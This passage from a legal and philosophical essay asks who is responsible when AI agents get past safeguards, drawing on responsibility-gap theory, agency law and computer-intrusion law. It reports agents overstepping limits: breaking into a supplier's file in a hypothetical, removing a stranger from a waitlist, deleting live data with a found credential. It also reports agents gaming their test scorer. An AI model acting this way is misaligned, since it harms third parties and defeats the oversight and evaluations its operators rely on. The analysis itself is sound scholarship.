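Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. As Himmelreich reconstructs it, Sparrow rules out the candidates for responsibility one by one. The commander is ruled out because he lacked control over the machine's decision, and the machine because it is not a moral agent. Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case where a merely minimal agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

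A human assistant would be responsible for breaking into the supplier's file, and also for sending it to a dozen competing shops even if they were allowed to read it. So if the people involved have good excuses, there can be a responsibility gap in version 2 just as in version 5. A bypass makes the gap easier to notice because breaking in is so obviously something someone should answer for.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that there are at least four gaps, which need different remedies:

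- **Culpability.** Nobody deserves blame, because nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented the harm. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- **Moral accountability.** People cannot explain their actions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that an AI system produced. The shopkeeper may be unable to tell the supplier why its file ended up in the report.
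- **Public accountability.** Citizens cannot get an explanation of a public body's decision, perhaps because the body relied on a private company's system. This would matter if a city council had used the assistant.
- **Active responsibility.** People who design or use AI are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A shopkeeper who never considers what an agent might do to suppliers is an example.

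Excusing the user after a bypass addresses only culpability, and could weaken active responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people have less incentive to prevent harm when they can legitimately avoid blame for it. If users knew that a bypass would excuse them, they would have less reason to choose an agent that respects barriers. They might prefer one that doesn't, since they would benefit when a bypass succeeded and could deny responsibility when someone complained.

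### Ways of filling the gap

Tigard writes that anyone who accepts that there is a responsibility gap must either hold back on deploying artificial moral agents, at least without human oversight, or update moral and legal norms quickly. Elsewhere, Tigard argues that there is no such gap. Several other philosophers agree, and think that existing ways of assigning responsibility to people still work. They can point out that people have long delegated work to employees, animals and machines whose behavior they could not fully predict.

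In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke uses the military chain of command to assign responsibility for autonomous weapons, because it already divides responsibility among people at different levels and limits what subordinates may do. A company with clear rules about who may deploy an agent could do something similar. The shopkeeper has no such hierarchy and no authority over the developer or the supplier.

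Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame, but argues that computing professionals still have a duty to take responsibility for harm done by systems they develop, because of the special connection between their own agency and those systems. He calls this vicarious responsibility. Anthropic came close to this when it approached the fixes after its incidents as though the responsibility were its alone, although the company was also partly at fault.

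Goetze's argument is about professionals, but part of it might extend to users. Bird chose to have the agent act on his behalf, so he could have owed the person who lost their place an explanation and an apology even if he did nothing wrong. Another philosophical proposal goes further: people can be strictly answerable for harm without being at fault, so there would be an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. On either view, the user would owe the victim something whether the agent had used a permission or bypassed a safeguard.

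### The danger of blaming the nearest person

Philosophers who write about responsibility gaps worry that nobody will be to blame, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the wrong person will be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the people behind it.

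Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but other people had designed the confusing control room, and managers had ignored repeated problems with the filters that set off the accident.

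Users of AI agents can end up in the same position. An agent's maker can point to the permission the user granted, even if the user had no practical way of knowing what it covered. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* gives a good reason to hold users responsible for foreseeable acts, but permission alone does not show that an act was foreseeable. PocketOS, for example, had not realised that the credential its agent found could delete live data.

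The comparison has limits, because the shopkeeper chose to use an agent and hoped to profit from it, while the plant's operators were doing their jobs with equipment that others had chosen. An employee whose firm requires her to supervise an agent is more like the operators. Suppose she approves hundreds of its requests a day, and one approval lets it leak a customer's file. Her approval is on record, so she is easy to blame. If the agent had bypassed a safeguard instead, people would probably excuse her. She deserves to be excused in both cases, because she was working under the same pressure and had the same small chance of noticing the problem.

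## When an agent disobeys, is its principal still liable?

An employer can be liable for what an employee did without being to blame for it. If a delivery driver runs somebody over, the firm usually has to pay, even if it trained the driver well and could not have prevented the accident. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. So even if the shopkeeper in the supplier example is blameless, the shopkeeper may still owe the supplier $20,000.

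In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. Most employees are agents in this sense. Courts have been deciding for more than 150 years whether principals are liable for acts they had forbidden their agents to do.

### Authority and scope of employment

American courts often rely on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of the case law by an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2.01, a person acts with actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act that way.

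Actual authority can cover steps the principal never mentioned. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss tells them to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when other services cost $100 and $75. The boss didn't say how to send the document, so the assistant probably had authority to choose the expensive service.

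Under section 2.03, apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal said or did. Suppose a shop tells its suppliers that its manager places all its orders, but privately forbids the manager to spend more than $1,000. A supplier who doesn't know about the limit can still hold the shop to a $5,000 order.

Scope of employment matters most when an employee commits a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence or trespass. Under sections 2.04 and 7.07, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit while doing assigned work or anything else under the employer's control. An act falls outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

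An employer can be liable for an act within the scope of employment even if the employee had no actual authority for it. For example, a firm is liable when its drivers are careless on the job, although it did not authorise them to be. The rule applies only to employees, whom the Restatement defines as agents whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how they do their work. Someone who hires an independent removal company is usually not liable for its driving.

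### When the employer had forbidden the act

In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the path of a rival company's bus to obstruct it. His employer had given its drivers a card with instructions not to "race with or obstruct another omnibus". The judge told the jury that the company was liable if the driver had acted for its purposes, but not if he had acted for his own. The jury found the company liable, and the appeal court upheld the verdict despite the card.

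In *Rose v Plenty* (1976), a milkman paid a 13-year-old boy to help on his round, although his employer had forbidden staff to let children help. The boy was injured because the milkman drove the float carelessly. The Court of Appeal ruled two to one that the employer was liable. Lord Justice Scarman pointed out that the boy was on the float to deliver milk and collect empty bottles, which was the employer's business.

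An employer is not liable if the employee was doing a different job altogether. In *Iqbal v London Transport Executive* (1973), a parked bus was blocking another due to leave a garage. The driver, Mohammad Iqbal, asked his conductor to fetch an engineer to move it. The conductor, who had never driven a bus and knew he must not, tried to move it himself and crushed Iqbal between the two vehicles. The Court of Appeal held that London Transport was not vicariously liable, because driving was not part of a conductor's job.

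The court distinguished between a prohibition that limits the job itself and one that only regulates how the employee does it. The distinction is hard to apply. In *London County Council v Cattermoles Garages Ltd* (1953), a garage was liable for an employee's driving even though he had no licence and it had expressly forbidden him to drive. His job included moving vehicles by pushing them, so driving one was a forbidden way of doing his work. Iqbal's lawyer had similarly argued that a conductor's job was to help get the bus onto the road, so the outcome depended on how broadly the court described the job.

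Lord Justice Megaw regretted the result in *Iqbal*. He found it odd that an employer could be liable when an employee committed fraud against its interests, but not when a conductor broke a rule while trying to help. But he considered it settled that an employee's intention to benefit the employer did not make the employer liable for an act outside the job.

Lawyers also distinguish between a detour and a frolic, after an English case of 1834. Baron Parke said that a master was liable for servants who took a detour while on his business, but not for a servant who was "going on a frolic of his own". In *Storey v Ashton* (1869), an employer was not liable when a driver returning from a delivery set off in another direction on a clerk's private errand and ran somebody over. The Indian case *Sitaram Motilal Kalal v. Santanuprasad Jaishankar Bhatt* quotes the English court's explanation that a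 master is responsible only while the servant is acting in the course of employment.

### Is a break-in a detour or a frolic?

None of these employees had to get past a barrier. Suppose the shopkeeper had sent a human clerk to research the supplier's prices, and the clerk had picked the lock on a filing cabinet to find the discounts. The clerk would have had no actual authority to pick the lock, but would still have been researching prices for the shopkeeper, so the break-in looks like a detour.

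Deliberate wrongdoing can be within the scope of employment. In one of the Restatement's examples, a junior manager at a fast-food restaurant loses his temper while dealing with a customer's complaint and slams his fist into a stack of trays, one of which injures the customer. The employer is liable because dealing with complaints was the manager's job. The employer would not be liable if the manager followed the customer into the car park and attacked him over a personal insult.

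The Maine Supreme Judicial Court quoted these examples in *Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC* (2024). A McDonald's worker had shouted a racial slur at two customers in the restaurant's car park. The court accepted that conduct does not fall outside the scope of employment "merely because an employee disregards the employer's instructions", but held that the restaurant's owner was not vicariously liable because the slur served no purpose of the business.

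The owner's rules still counted in its favour. It had a zero-tolerance policy on discrimination, trained its staff in it, had received no earlier complaints about the worker, and dismissed him within a week. The court treated this as evidence that nobody could reasonably have thought the slur would serve the business. A company that forbids its AI agents to hack, and enforces the rule, could make a similar argument. The argument would be weaker if a break-in produced information for the user's report, because that would be useful to the task.

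An older version of the Restatement gives the shopkeeper a better defence. It lists factors for deciding whether an unauthorised act is close enough to the job, including whether the employer had reason to expect it, how far it departed from the normal way of doing the work, and whether it was a serious crime. A break-in would probably count in the shopkeeper's favour on all three. This partly supports the intuition that a bypass makes the user less responsible, but the factors are not specifically about barriers. A clerk who forged a letter to obtain the discounts would also have committed a crime and departed from normal methods.

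A principal may not be liable even when the agent used access it was given. In 2014, an auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues because of a grudge. The company had given him the data for his work. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because the leak was a frolic, an act for his own purposes rather than his employer's.

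Today's AI agents seem more likely to take detours than to go on frolics. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) finds limited but growing evidence that they pursue interests of their own. When they get past barriers, they usually do so to complete a task. The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case, because OpenAI's agents were trying to fool the scorer of their own test. They were working on the assigned task in a way that would have defeated its purpose, rather like an employee who falsifies sales figures to meet a target.

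### Why the employer pays

One reason for vicarious liability is that the employer expects to gain from the work, so it seems fair that it should also bear the losses its workers cause. A second is that employers choose their staff and organise the work, so making them pay encourages them to prevent harm, and may do so better than suing an employee who has little money.

Employers also create risks by running a business. A company with a hundred vans on the road can expect some accidents, however careful it is, and can insure against them. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Paula Dalley's view that a principal who chooses to do business through an agent must bear the foreseeable consequences of that choice. The Restatement uses the same reasoning to limit liability. A comment on section 7.07 says that an employer cannot effectively control intentional misconduct that is distinct from the assigned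 work, and that such misconduct may have as much to do with the rest of the employee's life as with the job.

This limit fits AI agents poorly because the assistant has no grudge or private errand that would explain a break-in. If it gets past a barrier to finish a report, the cause is its training, its instructions and the task, so the break-in is a risk of using such an agent for such work. That is a reason to make someone who benefits from the agent pay, though not necessarily the shopkeeper.

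### Adopting the act afterwards

A principal who had not authorised an act can become liable by approving it later, which is called ratification. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement Third of Agency, quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018), ratification gives the earlier act the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. In the United States, ratification applies to torts as well as contracts, according to *Ratification* by Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement.

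A principal can approve an agent's act without saying so. DeMott writes that a court may infer consent if the principal receives and keeps the benefit of the act. But the principal must know all the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act.

DeMott describes a 2008 Colorado case in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer that had paid the lawyer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping the fund's money. The court was not persuaded that he had clearly ratified it, because nothing he signed said that accepting the payment would ratify the settlement.

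A principal who ratifies a deal also becomes responsible for how the agent obtained it, including any lies the agent told to win it. *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a California model jury instruction published on Justia, cites a ruling that a principal cannot split a transaction and accept only the benefits.

After his agent removed a stranger from the gym waitlist, Andrew Bird told it to undo the removal, so he probably did not ratify what it had done. He kept the place he had gained, but keeping a benefit is weak evidence of consent when it cannot be returned, and leaving the waitlist would not have restored the stranger's place. Bird's legal position would have been much worse if he had thanked the agent and asked it to remove the next person.

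If the agent also made bookings beyond the gym's normal limit, and Bird kept them after learning how the agent had made them, the gym would have a better argument that he had ratified those bookings, because he could have cancelled them.

The shopkeeper could also ratify the assistant's conduct. If the shopkeeper learned that the assistant broke through a barrier to get the discounts, then used them to negotiate a lower price, the shopkeeper would be adopting the break-in as well as the information. If the shopkeeper believed that the account had access to the file, using the discounts would not ratify the break-in, because the shopkeeper would not know a material fact. A bypass therefore makes ratification harder to prove, because the principal must know about the bypass too, but a principal who does know is responsible for more.

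### Can software be an agent in law?

All of this assumes that an AI system can be a legal agent. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons in which both sides consent, and software cannot consent. A comment in the Restatement states that programs are instruments of the people who use them, and Kolt cites an article in which DeMott compared AI agents to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

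The comparison to a fax machine was made in 2006 and no longer fits AI agents, which, unlike a fax machine, decide how to carry out a task. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months from an investment of $100,000. The agent has to decide what to sell, to whom and how, much as a human agent must interpret a vague instruction. Agency law has rules for this. For example, an agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants and sometimes ask.

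However, exercising discretion does not give an AI agent legal status, and Kolt does not propose that courts treat AI agents as agents in law. He uses agency law to identify problems and suggest rules. Desai and Riedl also use it as a guide to what could go wrong, but they object more strongly to applying it directly. They argue that treating software like a person confuses the issues and could let the people behind it avoid accountability. They would rather limit agents through the interfaces that connect them to other software, and train them to put the user's interests first.

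Desai and Riedl also point out that agency law controls human agents partly through penalties. An agent who exceeds their authority may lose pay or face a lawsuit, but these penalties do not deter a program. This is a good objection to making an AI agent liable, but a weaker one to vicarious liability, which works mainly by giving the principal a reason to be careful. A court could hold a user or company liable for an AI agent's acts without treating the agent as a person.

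Calling software an instrument does prevent its principal from blaming the software. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024. But Air Canada had deployed the chatbot, which had only given false information on the airline's website, so the decision offers little guidance on whether a user is liable when their agent breaks into somebody else's system.

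Such a user may be better off as the owner of an instrument than as an employer. An employer is liable for an employee's tort even without being at fault. A program cannot commit a tort, so the shopkeeper has nothing to be vicariously liable for, and the supplier would normally have to show that the shopkeeper had done something wrong. The shopkeeper might therefore have to pay for a leak caused by a clerk but not for the same leak caused by an AI agent.

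That gap is hard to justify. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. The supplier loses the same amount either way and did not choose which kind of agent the shopkeeper used. Still, a shopkeeper can interview, train and supervise a clerk but can do little to change how the assistant behaves. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument for making somebody liable for the leak than for making the shopkeeper liable.

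### Who would the principal be?

A principal normally benefits from the agent's work and controls the agent. With AI agents, the benefit and the control can belong to different parties. For example, a shopkeeper who has an AI assistant write a report benefits from the work, chooses the task and can stop using the service. The software company that deploys the assistant chooses its instructions and tools. The developer has the most influence over how the assistant behaves but knows nothing about the report.

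| Possible principal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper (user) | Sets the task and gets the report | Has little control over how the assistant works |
| The software company (deployer) | Sets instructions, chooses tools and earns fees | Does not choose the particular task |
| The developer | Trains the model and can change its behaviour | The report is not for the developer |

The Restatement already allows two or more principals to appoint the same agent for the same matter (section 3.16). It also covers subagents, whom an agent appoints to do work for the agent's principal (section 3.15). If the assistant were a subagent, the software company would be the shopkeeper's agent and would be responsible to the shopkeeper for what the assistant did. This fits the way people buy AI services, although the company may state in its terms that it does not promise perfect performance.

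The shopkeeper would then be more like a removal company's customer than an employer, and customers are usually not liable for an independent company's torts. Bird is closer to an employer because he ran his own copy of the agent software, with no deployer between him and the agent. OpenAI was the only plausible principal for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The principal's identity therefore depends on how people obtain and run an agent, not on whether it later bypasses a barrier.

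Kolt quotes a warning that if liability depends on control, operators could avoid it by failing to control their programs. The Restatement partly guards against this, because the right to control counts even if the employer doesn't use it. A company that could have restricted its agent would gain nothing by leaving it unsupervised. But a user who never had much control would have a defence. Kolt suggests looking instead at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. This would often point to the deployer or developer, whether the agent misused a permission or bypassed a safeguard.

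### The five versions under agency law

Suppose a court treated the assistant as though it were the shopkeeper's employee. This is the assumption least favourable to the shopkeeper.

| Version | Did the assistant have actual authority to leak the discounts? | Was the leak within the scope of employment? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Order | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Granted permission | Doubtful, since access to the file did not include permission to share it | Yes |
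| 3. Open path | Doubtful, and less likely than in version 2 | Yes |
| 4. Breach of instruction | No | Yes |
| 5. Bypass | No | Probably |

Actual authority weakens across the versions, roughly as the intuition predicts. But the shopkeeper's liability for a tort would depend on scope of employment, which changes very little. In versions 2 to 5, the assistant is writing the report the shopkeeper asked for. The deployer's instruction in version 4 resembles the bus company's card in *Limpus*, so disobeying it does not free the shopkeeper from liability. In version 5, the shopkeeper could argue that breaking into a system is a different job from writing a report, just as driving was a different job from conducting in *Iqbal*. But a rule book defined the conductor's job, whereas the shopkeeper gave the assistant only a goal. The more open the task, the harder it is to argue that any method of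 achieving it was outside the job.

Apparent authority separates version 2 from the others. The supplier let the assistant open the file because it was using the shopkeeper's account. DeMott notes that a principal can be liable when an agent uses apparent authority to commit a tort, for example by taking property that someone entrusted to the agent. The supplier might argue this even if the assistant did not count as an employee. In version 3 the file was unprotected, so the supplier was not relying on who opened it, and in versions 4 and 5 it was trying to keep agents out. This supports holding the user more responsible when the agent uses a permission it was granted, but the difference arises between versions 2 and 3, before any barrier is involved.

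The lock could also make the shopkeeper's legal position worse. An employer is vicariously liable only if there was a tort, and the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. The supplier may have no claim against anyone for the leak in version 3, where it left its discount list unprotected, but it has a much better claim in version 5, where the lock was in place. If the court treats the shopkeeper as the assistant's employer, the shopkeeper could therefore owe $20,000 for a leak that would have created no liability had the path been open.

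## How does computer-intrusion law decide what was unauthorised, and who did it?

A safeguard matters more in computer-intrusion law than in agency law. Responsibility under agency law depended mostly on whether the assistant was doing the shopkeeper's work, which it could be doing even while breaking into a file. Intrusion law protects a computer's owner, so it starts with what the owner allowed.

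The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It is a criminal law, but victims can also sue under it. A summary by a legal publisher, SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), lists what a claimant must show in a case about taking information:

- The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
- The defendant did so "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access".
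- The defendant obtained information from a protected computer, which includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce.
- The loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

An agent that gets past a barrier raises two questions that have to be answered separately. One is whether the access was authorised, which determines whether anyone wronged the computer's owner. The other is who accessed the computer, and therefore whose act it was.

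### When is access unauthorised?

A person acts "without authorization" if they have no right to enter the system at all, like a stranger who guesses a password. A person "exceeds authorized access" if they are allowed to enter the system but then get into a part that is off limits to them.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that misusing information one is entitled to see does not count as exceeding authorised access. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use, although his department's policy forbade such a search. The Court treated each part of a system as having a gate that is either up or down for a given person, and the sergeant's gate was up, meaning he was allowed in. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) explains that the policy limited why he could search the database,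 not whether he could enter it. The Court warned that the opposite reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

The Act therefore leaves out much of what people consider when they blame a user, including motive. Someone who opens a permitted file in order to leak it has not exceeded their access.

In *Van Buren*, the Court did not decide whether only technical limits can be gates, or whether contracts and policies can be too. This matters a great deal for agents because many of the limits they meet are stated only in words, such as a website's terms of use or a mark that closes a file to AI.

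Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, differ on what makes access unauthorised. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had used software to collect data from public LinkedIn profiles. The court held that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorisation, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). LinkedIn clearly objected to such software, since its systems blocked about 95 million automated attempts a day, but its objection did not make access to public pages unauthorised. A lower court nevertheless found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

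In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the data was behind a login. Facebook users had willingly given their login details to Power, a rival service. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power carried on. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could withdraw Power's access whatever the users had agreed to. Power therefore needed permission from both the users and Facebook.

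*Power Ventures* suggests that an owner can make access unauthorised with words, at least when it tells one specific company to stay out altogether. The police policy in *Van Buren* was different because it limited what people who were allowed into the system could do there.

### Amazon and the shopping assistant

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's own computer. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon with the user's account. The Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

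Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Amazon later tried technical blocks and sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop. The blocks worked at first, but Perplexity chose not to have the browser announce when the Assistant was active. Such an announcement would have let Amazon keep the Assistant out. Amazon sued in November 2025.

The dispute therefore involved a safeguard that stopped working, but it differs from the bypasses in the companies' tests because Perplexity decided in advance how its product would present itself to Amazon. The Assistant did not devise a way past the blocks while shopping for a user.

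On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney followed *Power Ventures* and granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported. The Ninth Circuit temporarily suspended her order a week later, the day before it was due to take effect.

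At the June hearing, the appeal judges seemed unsure which comparison to use. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers itself. Judge John Hinderaker said that the Act was "not really built" to consider AI, according to a Reuters report republished by Stockopedia.

On 4 August, the court threw out the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers. The court did not decide whether any access was authorised. Following *Van Buren*, it took access to mean entering a computer system or part of one, and then considered who had entered Amazon's systems.

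The court held that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. Perplexity did not access Amazon directly, because the company's servers never communicated with Amazon's. The Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon under the Act, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges' view that the Assistant, whatever its abilities, is "a tool, not a person". The court also rejected the possibility that Perplexity had used the Assistant as its tool for getting in, holding that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not by themselves amount to entry.

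The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access broke the law, users who helped it might also be committing a crime. The court doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI-assisted browser.

The court's description of the Assistant as a tool rules out blaming the software, as Porter and colleagues would, but it doesn't establish whose tool the Assistant was. The user set the task and Perplexity's servers determined the steps, so both directed it. Judge Tung's comparison with a key fits those facts about as well as the court's does. The deciding fact seems to have been that the requests to Amazon came from the user's machine.

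### What the court left open

The court limited its decision to these facts. It did not decide whether other evidence could show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant so closely that the company itself gained access, or whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the court did not decide whether the access was authorised or whether Amazon had proved the necessary loss. *Power Ventures* is still good law, but the court noted that the earlier decision had assumed access without discussing it.

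Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime statute failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly and also covers causing someone else's access, but the court still held that the user was the person gaining access.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the court to reconsider. It argued that the judges had failed to defer to the lower court's findings of fact and to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. According to MLex (2026), it also warned that the ruling exposed website owners to the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of agents, and said that owners were best placed to guard against these. The court rejected the request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ruling concerned only the injunction, so the lawsuit continues in the district court.

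### Why neither question divides the fault

A court can decide who accessed a computer without deciding who was careless. Suppose two developers train equally reckless agents, and one runs its agent in the customer's browser while the other runs its agent on its own servers. After the Amazon decision, the first developer has a strong defence under the Act and the second may have none.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies that operate agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. This is sensible advice for avoiding liability under the Act, but following it would not make any agent less likely to break into a computer system.

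Authorisation is no better as a measure of fault, because it concerns the relationship between the owner and whoever entered. It doesn't show whether the user gave a careless instruction, or whether the developer knew from its tests that the agent ignored refusals. Answering either question also doesn't produce percentages like those the jury assigned in the case of the post-hole digger.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog that published McCarthy's post, asked what the ruling in Perplexity's favour means for its users. Amazon might now sue them instead, and the court expressly said that Amazon can still regulate its own users through its terms of service. For most of them the risk under the Act looks small, because they were using their own accounts. Being treated as the person who accessed a computer becomes a problem for a user only when the agent goes somewhere the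 user was not allowed to go.

Goldman also expects courts to look more closely at what a provider does to help, and thinks the provider will be treated as the one who acted once its help crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line". He points to a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, but RMG relayed their purchase requests through its own network. Under the reasoning in the Amazon case, RMG might have argued that only the brokers accessed Ticketmaster's site.

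### Should an agent inherit its user's authorisation?

Wu argues that where an agent runs is a poor test of who accessed a computer, because companies are moving agents from users' machines to their own servers. ChatGPT's agent, for example, runs on its own virtual computer. Under that test, a shopper who asks two agents for the same pair of shoes could count as accessing the shop's site through the agent on their own machine but not through the one on a company's server.

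Wu proposes asking whose task the agent was performing. Courts would presume that an agent performing a user's task has the user's authorisation, and that its provider does too. The site's owner could rebut this by showing that the provider had used the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product.

Wu gives three reasons. First, under agency law, an account holder's rights extend to people acting on their behalf, though only for the task and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to it. Second, Wu reasons from *Van Buren* that someone who may enter a system doesn't lose that right by using software the owner dislikes, just as the sergeant did not lose his by having a forbidden purpose. Third, fair warning requires that people be able to tell whether they are committing a federal crime, and they can't if it depends on which machine the software runs on.

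Under this proposal, it would not matter that Perplexity had got past Amazon's blocks, because they checked what software the customer was using rather than whether the customer had a valid account. Wu calls such a block "a terms-of-service limit dressed in code". If Wu is right, not every technical barrier is a gate, and an agent can bypass some barriers without committing an intrusion. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with *Power Ventures*, where the users also had valid accounts, and *Van Buren* did not settle the question. But Wu's approach is fairer to users, who could otherwise break the law by using a browser that the site blocks.

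The presumption works best when the user could have done the same thing by hand, and is less useful when the user authorised the task but not the entry into the computer system.

In version 5 of the supplier example, the shopkeeper had no right to open the confidential file, so the assistant could not inherit one from the shopkeeper. Wu accepts this, since under the proposal an agent's entry is authorised only as far as the user's own entry would be. The presumption therefore gives the right answer on authorisation.

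Wu uses the same test to decide whose act the break-in was, and it does worse there. The assistant opened the file to complete the shopkeeper's report, and neither the software company nor the developer was pursuing a project of its own, so the break-in would count as the shopkeeper's access. Wu could reply that breaking in was not necessary or incidental to writing a report. That would show that the shopkeeper had not authorised it, but not that the provider was acting for its own purposes. Because the test offers only a choice between the user's task and the provider's, it doesn't account for an agent that carries out the user's task by means the user never approved.

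The deletion at PocketOS raises a different difficulty. The coding agent used one of the firm's own credentials to delete the firm's own data. PocketOS had not authorised this, but it was entitled to delete its own data. Under the presumption, its cloud provider, Railway, could hardly complain of an intrusion when its system had accepted the credential. But the party with a grievance was PocketOS, and its dispute with its suppliers was about who should have prevented the mistake. Finding that the agent had inherited PocketOS's authorisation would not help to settle that dispute.

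### The supplier's file under the Act

Suppose that the assistant runs in the shopkeeper's browser, as Comet's does, and that the supplier sues under the Act.

| Version | Was opening the file unauthorised? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Order | No | The account had access, and the purpose doesn't matter |
| 2. Granted permission | No | The account had access |
| 3. Open path | Probably not | No gate stood in front of the file |
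| 4. Breach of instruction | Unclear, but probably not | The limit was only in words |
| 5. Bypass | Yes | The gate was down |

The shopkeeper is most blameworthy in Version 1, having deliberately ordered the leak, but the Act doesn't apply because the supplier had given the account access to the file. The supplier would have to rely on contract or trade-secret law.

Version 3 resembles *hiQ*, although LinkedIn's profiles were public by design and the supplier exposed its file by mistake. A court might have more sympathy for the supplier, but to rule in its favour, the court would have to explain how an owner's intention to restrict a file is enough to make access unauthorised.

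In version 4, the deployer's instruction to obey the supplier's mark has no effect on authorisation, because the deployer doesn't own the supplier's website and can't control access to it. Only the supplier's mark could matter, and two cases Wu cites suggest it would not be enough to make the agent's access unauthorised. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that a company did not break California's computer-crime statute by downloading files with automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited, because it was allowed to take the files. In *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025), another federal appeals court refused to extend the Act to breaches of an employer's computer-use policies, partly because the employer could sue on other grounds.

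The shopkeeper's position is weaker than Rimini's, because the shopkeeper's account had no permission to open the file by any method. The supplier could also cite *Power Ventures*. A letter from the supplier forbidding the shopkeeper any further use of its website would resemble the one Facebook sent. A mark on a file is less direct, and a shopkeeper who never saw it had no chance to comply.

Version 5 is the clearest intrusion, provided the barrier checks who may see the file. Even Wu would treat such a barrier as a gate. Disobeying an instruction and defeating a barrier can therefore have different legal results under computer-intrusion law, whereas both probably fell within the scope of employment when the assistant counted as an employee. Of the bodies of law considered so far, this one most strongly supports the idea that a bypass is special.

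However, it does not support moving responsibility away from the user. On the reasoning in the Amazon case, the shopkeeper is the person who accessed the supplier's computer in all five versions. The barrier makes a lawful, or at least arguably lawful, entry unlawful, but it does not change who entered. The shopkeeper's best defence is that the Act punishes only intentional access. If that defence succeeds and the deployer and developer did not access anything, the supplier has nobody to sue under the Act for a clear intrusion.

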